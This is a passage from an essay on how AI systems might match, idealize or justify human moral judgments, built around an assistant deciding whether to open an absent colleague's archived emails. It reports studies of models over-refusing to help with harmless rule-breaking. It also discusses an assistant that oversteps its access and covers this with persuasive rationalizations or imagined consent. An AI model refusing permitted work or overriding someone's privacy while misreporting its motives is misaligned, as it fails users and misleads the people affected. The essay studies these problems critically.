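An AI that copied human reasoning might also lack the outside supports that people have. Lazar points out that people are rarely coherent, but institutions hold them to account and other people informally enforce the norms. A colleague who opened Chloe's archive would have to face her when she got back. An assistant that reasoned the same way but wouldn't have to face her might behave worse. Lazar thinks developers may be able to build equivalents of some of these supports for AI systems, and his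 group is exploring how.

### Standards for the robot and for its engineers

Matching human reasoning assumes that people want machines to follow the standards they apply to each other. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 US adults. Participants considered a runaway train carrying four miners who will die unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four agents.

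| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot much alike, and the gap in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). When the story mentioned the engineers, fewer people thought the robot's action was permissible, a statistically significant drop from both the repairman and the plain robot. Approval of the engineers was about as low, with p-values around the usual threshold of 0.05. The result was weaker for the question about what the agent should do, where both programming versions scored significantly lower than the plain robot but not significantly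 lower than the repairman.

Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based standards once they can see the human design behind a machine. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a policy for every future accident, and the researchers suggest that people may object either to that policy or to giving a machine such decisions at all. Chen and Xie had a language model sort participants' written explanations. Robots' lack of moral agency was the main reason in 12 per cent of those about the programmed robot and 8 per cent of those about the plain robot. They treat this analysis as tentative.

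Every repair robot has programmers, so people who read about the plain robot were judging the same kind of machine without being reminded of them. A developer who wants to match human standards has to decide which group to match. Here she would get the same answer either way, because most people approved in all four versions. But in a closer case, such as Ned's, a drop of nine points would turn a majority into a minority. Collecting more verdicts won't show whether the reminder is a distraction, like the order in which people read two cases, or draws attention to something relevant, since engineers decide in advance and have time to think.

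People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Eighty-nine participants said the agent should divert the train even though doing so was impermissible, and 43 said it was permissible but the agent shouldn't do it. If the developer goes ahead with matching, she should probably ask people about her own situation. For David's assistant, that means asking not only whether a colleague may open another's archive, but also whether a company may build software that opens colleagues' archives when it judges this harmless.

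### Reasoning under better conditions

People already correct their own judgments. If Daniel condemned a doctor for lying and then learned that the doctor had misread the scan, he would withdraw the accusation. Idealizing human reasoning takes this further, to what people would conclude if nothing had misled them.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact. Requiring it to know the moral facts too would make the definition circular. The observer can also vividly imagine how everyone involved would feel. It has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for particular people, never contradicts itself, and is otherwise a normal human being.

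Such an observer already knows what Chloe's emails say, so it would have no need to open them. We could instead ask what it would advise the assistant to do. But it might recommend opening the thread because it knows the contents are harmless, which the assistant can usually only guess before reading them. Good advice has to allow for what the assistant doesn't know, so someone must decide which facts the observer should set aside.

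In 2018 the ethicists Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor, software based on Firth's idea. It would be as consistent and dispassionate as Firth's observer but apply its user's own principles, so two users could get opposite advice. If David cares most about his team's jobs and Chloe about her privacy, his advisor might recommend opening the thread and hers might recommend objecting. That is fine for a tool that helps one person think, and Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the advisor would strengthen its user's autonomy. But their proposal doesn't settle what an assistant that deals with both David and Chloe should do.

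They also hoped the advisor would help people reach reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments about particular cases fit together. John Rawls made this idea central to modern moral philosophy. For example, suppose Ruth applies it to Chloe's archive.

Ruth begins with judgments she made calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. She is confident that nobody should read a colleague's private letters, and equally confident that a team in a hurry may take a work file from an absent colleague's desk. She looks for a principle that explains both judgments and tries "ask before you look at anything in a personal place." Then she tests it on Chloe's thread. The principle forbids opening the thread, but opening it seems to her much like taking the file.

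Ruth can revise either the judgment or the principle, and neither automatically takes priority. She first changes the principle to "ask before you look at anything the owner would want to hide." That would permit reading a dull diary, which she thinks is wrong, so she tries "ask before you look at anything the owner has chosen to keep to herself." Software moved the thread to the archive, so Chloe didn't choose to keep it to herself, and the new principle permits opening it. Ruth then considers arguments for rival principles, including ones she dislikes, and keeps revising until her principles and judgments no longer conflict.

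Jiang and colleagues use Rawls's method to present Delphi as one part of a larger project. Delphi learns common judgments from the bottom up, but a complete system would also need principles of justice that can overrule widely held beliefs. This partly answers the complaint that Delphi treats opinion as the moral standard, but only for a system that has those principles.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a much more ambitious version in 2004. His coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. An AI system would work out what people would want under these conditions and act on those wishes where they agree.

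### Who decides which conditions are better

Anyone who idealizes human reasoning has to choose the ideal conditions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for researchers who try to correct people's preferences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what people would want with full information. It argues that preferences can't settle what counts as full information or which influences distort a choice, so the researcher has to bring in a view about what is good for people.

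Choosing the ideal conditions for moral reasoning depends on moral intuitions like those that idealizing was supposed to correct. Firth's ideal observer has no special feelings for particular people, but someone who thinks that loving a person helps us see what matters would design a different observer. Being dispassionate isn't obviously an advantage either, since patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage often neglect intentions when they make moral judgments.

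Some conditions are hardly controversial, though. Almost nobody thinks a judgment about Chloe's archive is better if the judge has misread the case, contradicts himself or has taken a bribe. A developer can correct for these faults and leave the disputed conditions alone. This modest idealizing would be much like the selective correction that Greene's work suggests, and many disagreements would remain.

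Even with fixed conditions, reflection could lead to different conclusions. Elena thinks that Oscar may throw the switch and that Ned may not. Suppose she also comes to accept the principle that it makes no moral difference whether a death is a means or a side effect. She can't keep all three beliefs, but any two of them are consistent. If she first settles Oscar's case and the principle, she will conclude that Ned may throw the switch too. If she first settles Ned's case and the principle, she will conclude that neither man may. If she settles both cases first, she will reject the principle. She makes no mistake of fact or logic on any of these routes. The finding that philosophers' principles shifted with the order of cases suggests that this is a real danger. Firth's definition has a similar weakness because ideal observers might disagree with each other, as Richard Brandt objected in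 1955.

Yudkowsky would have a system act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. A developer could do something similar on a small scale by having a model reflect on Chloe's case 100 times, varying the starting point and order. The answer is fairly stable if 95 of the runs end with the archive closed, but not if only 55 do. A stable answer could still be wrong, because all the runs could share a prejudice.

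People might also not recognize the result as their own. Yudkowsky used the term "distance" for the gap between an extrapolated wish and what a person could now understand or endorse. If a system reported that after centuries of thought people would want something that now appals them, we couldn't tell whether it had found an insight or made a mistake. We could ask it to explain each step, although Dale and Saad doubt that moral questions divide neatly into steps. The system would then be trying to justify its conclusion to people as they are now.

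### Grounds that people could accept

The justifiability approach makes this the standard from the start. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that an act is wrong if every set of principles that allows it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Philosophers call theories *contractualist* if they base right and wrong on what people could agree to. The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want for AI are contractualist in this broad sense, and Lazar has a similar aim when he asks for reasonable answers. Lazar takes his premise from Rawls that people in a liberal democracy hold many different views on deep moral questions.

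Justifiability is the aim least threatened by premise 3, because a system can be justifiable to people without thinking like them. If people usually find their reasons after reaching their verdicts, a system that copies them may learn to do the same. To be justifiable, a system needs reasons that withstand objections, however it found them.

Justifying an AI's outputs to people includes justifying them to those who disagree. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued in 2025 that three current methods, crowdsourcing moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training a model to follow a written constitution, fail to do this. They say that none of these methods gives people who reasonably disagree with a controversial output a good reason to believe it, or a good political reason to accept it anyway. For example, if someone objects to a kind lie, learning that 70 per cent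 of annotators approve of it doesn't explain why she should accept their judgment.

Schuster and Kilov regard this as an open problem, and requiring AI to be justifiable to people doesn't solve it. Ruth and Hana may both have reasonable grounds for their opposite views of the doctor's lie. But a system might find an option both could accept, such as helping the doctor ask the patient how much she wants to know.

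Refusing to help someone needs a justification too. Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models would help users get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused about as often in these cases as in cases where refusing was justified. Grok was just as undiscriminating, but tended to help in both. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the two apart. A model that refuses by citing only an absurd rule hasn't given the user grounds she has reason to accept.

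When Chloe gets back, the assistant could tell her that it opened only that thread, which was about work and which she and the whole team needed. She might accept this and still object to an assistant that opens her archive whenever it concludes she wouldn't mind. Scanlon's test applies to principles, so the assistant has to answer that objection too.

The three aims therefore give an assistant different reasons for opening this thread or leaving it alone. An assistant that matched the people in the imagined survey would leave it alone because there is an access log. One that followed Ruth's reflections would open it because Chloe never chose to keep it to herself. One that had to justify itself to Chloe would need a principle about archives that she couldn't reasonably reject, and it doesn't seem to have one. Each decision also depends on a different fact. The first assistant might open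 the thread if the company stopped keeping logs. The second would leave it alone if Chloe had archived it herself, and the third could open it if she had agreed beforehand.

### When a rationalization survives too

A persuasive rationalization can also pass scrutiny. An assistant that opened the archive only because that was the easiest way to finish its task could still give Chloe a moving account of her colleagues' jobs.

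How serious this problem is depends on what acceptance means. If people actually have to accept the system's grounds, a developer can measure whether they do, but a system that out-argues champion debaters may win their acceptance too easily. If the grounds only have to be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, the system's eloquence shouldn't matter. But then someone has to judge what is reasonable, which again raises the problem of choosing ideal conditions.

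Lazar relies on coherence to expose ad hoc justifications. If the assistant opens Chloe's archive because it benefits her, it should also be willing to open David's when that would benefit him, and should leave Chloe's alone when only David would gain. An excuse made up for one occasion will often fail this test, but a prejudice that the system applies consistently could pass. The people affected therefore also need a chance to object, with the relevant facts and perhaps an advocate who argues as well as the system does.

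A developer could also test how much of the acceptance comes from eloquence by having the system argue to one group that the archive should be opened and to another that it should stay closed. If 80 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second accept the argument they hear, their acceptance is almost no evidence of what the assistant should do. Both choices may be reasonable, or the system may be able to make anything sound reasonable. If the figures are 80 and 20 per cent, acceptance is better evidence.

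### Agreement by shortcut

Levine and colleagues propose resource-rational contractualism, which combines an idealized standard with shortcuts like those people use. The standard is the agreement that everyone affected would reach with full information and unlimited time to negotiate. Because nobody has either, Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use the shortcuts to approximate the agreement, and they cite evidence that people do this too.

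A system can save effort by simulating a negotiation instead of holding one, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. It can also replace case-by-case bargaining with general rules, or with fixed weights for each person's welfare. Getting Chloe and David to discuss this thread would come closest to the ideal but take the most effort, while following a rule against opening archives would take the least. The assistant could also simulate their discussion, or it could use what Levine and colleagues call universalization, which means imagining that every assistant opened archives in such circumstances and asking whether people would accept the result.

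On this view, a good rule approximates an agreement, so a system that understands the rule's purpose can recognize when the rule doesn't apply. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone who would hear a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. Police who didn't know about the agreement would reasonably enforce the ban, but a system that knew about it would have grounds for an exception.

Levine and colleagues suggest a formula for choosing among these methods. They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by multiplying everyone's gains from it:

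B(x) = Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · … · Δuₙ(x)

Each Δu is how much better off one person is than if the parties didn't cooperate. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, but if one gains 9 and the other 1, it is only 9. The measure therefore favours sharing the gains. The system picks the method m with the highest expected value of

B(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

where xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to and C is the cost of using it.

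Suppose opening the thread would be worth 4 to Chloe and 6 to David. Simulating their negotiation leads the assistant to open it, while following the rule leaves everyone as they were. Each option's score is the product of the two gains, minus a penalty of 5 for simulating or 1 for following the rule. Simulation scores 4 × 6 − 5 = 19 and the rule scores 0 − 1 = −1, so the assistant should simulate. If the thread would save only a few minutes, with gains of 1 and 2, simulation scores 1 × 2 − 5 = −3 and the assistant should follow the rule.

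But the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we double the numbers on the utility scale, the small gains become 2 and 4, and simulation scores 8 − 5 = 3. The assistant should now simulate, although nothing about the emails has changed. To avoid this, the developer would have to rescale the costs too. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one option, and their experiment uses simpler instructions.

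The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 240 cases involving AI agents. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone and do little harm. In the other half, it would do serious harm for a small benefit. When told to follow rules, the models did well only where the rule gave the right answer. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both kinds of case but wrote the most text. Telling them to simulate a negotiation only if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate saved effort on the easy cases and kept accuracy fairly high.

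However, "nearly perfect" means that the models agreed with Levine and colleagues, who had set the correct answers by asking what would be mutually beneficial. The instructions for simulating a negotiation told the models to look for mutual benefit and ignore assumptions about rights and virtue, which is close to telling them how their answers would be graded. The experiment shows that models can use these methods when asked, but not whether the answers are morally right.

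Mutual benefit is also a questionable standard when people bargain from unequal positions. If Chloe will lose her job unless the launch succeeds, a simulated Chloe may agree to almost anything. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would work with other standards, including Scanlon's.

Chloe's was one of the cases where they thought the assistant should break the rule. DeepSeek R1's answer was to leave the thread alone, both when it had no guidance and when it had to follow rules. When it simulated a negotiation, its answer was to open the thread, because Chloe would probably consent for the sake of the bonus and her job.

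Under its instructions, the model also had to assume that its answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. That assumption is hard to accept for software that may run in thousands of offices. Suppose that when the assistant guesses someone would consent, it is right 95 per cent of the time. Each person who would have consented gains 4, and each person who wouldn't have loses 100. People whose archives it opens then lose an average of 1.2 each (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2). They would benefit on average only if it were right more than about 96 per cent of the time. Universalization could reveal this problem, but the mixed instruction let the models use only rules or a simulated negotiation.

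A simulation also gives Chloe no chance to speak for herself. The system responsible for finishing David's project decides what the imagined Chloe says, and it could reason like Haidt's lawyer, starting from the answer that helps the project and then imagining her consent to justify it. Levine and colleagues think real negotiation is particularly important in new situations that involve several people. The negotiation needn't take long here. The company could ask Chloe when she joins the project whether the assistant may open her archive in an emergency, and the assistant could then treat her answer as a rule.
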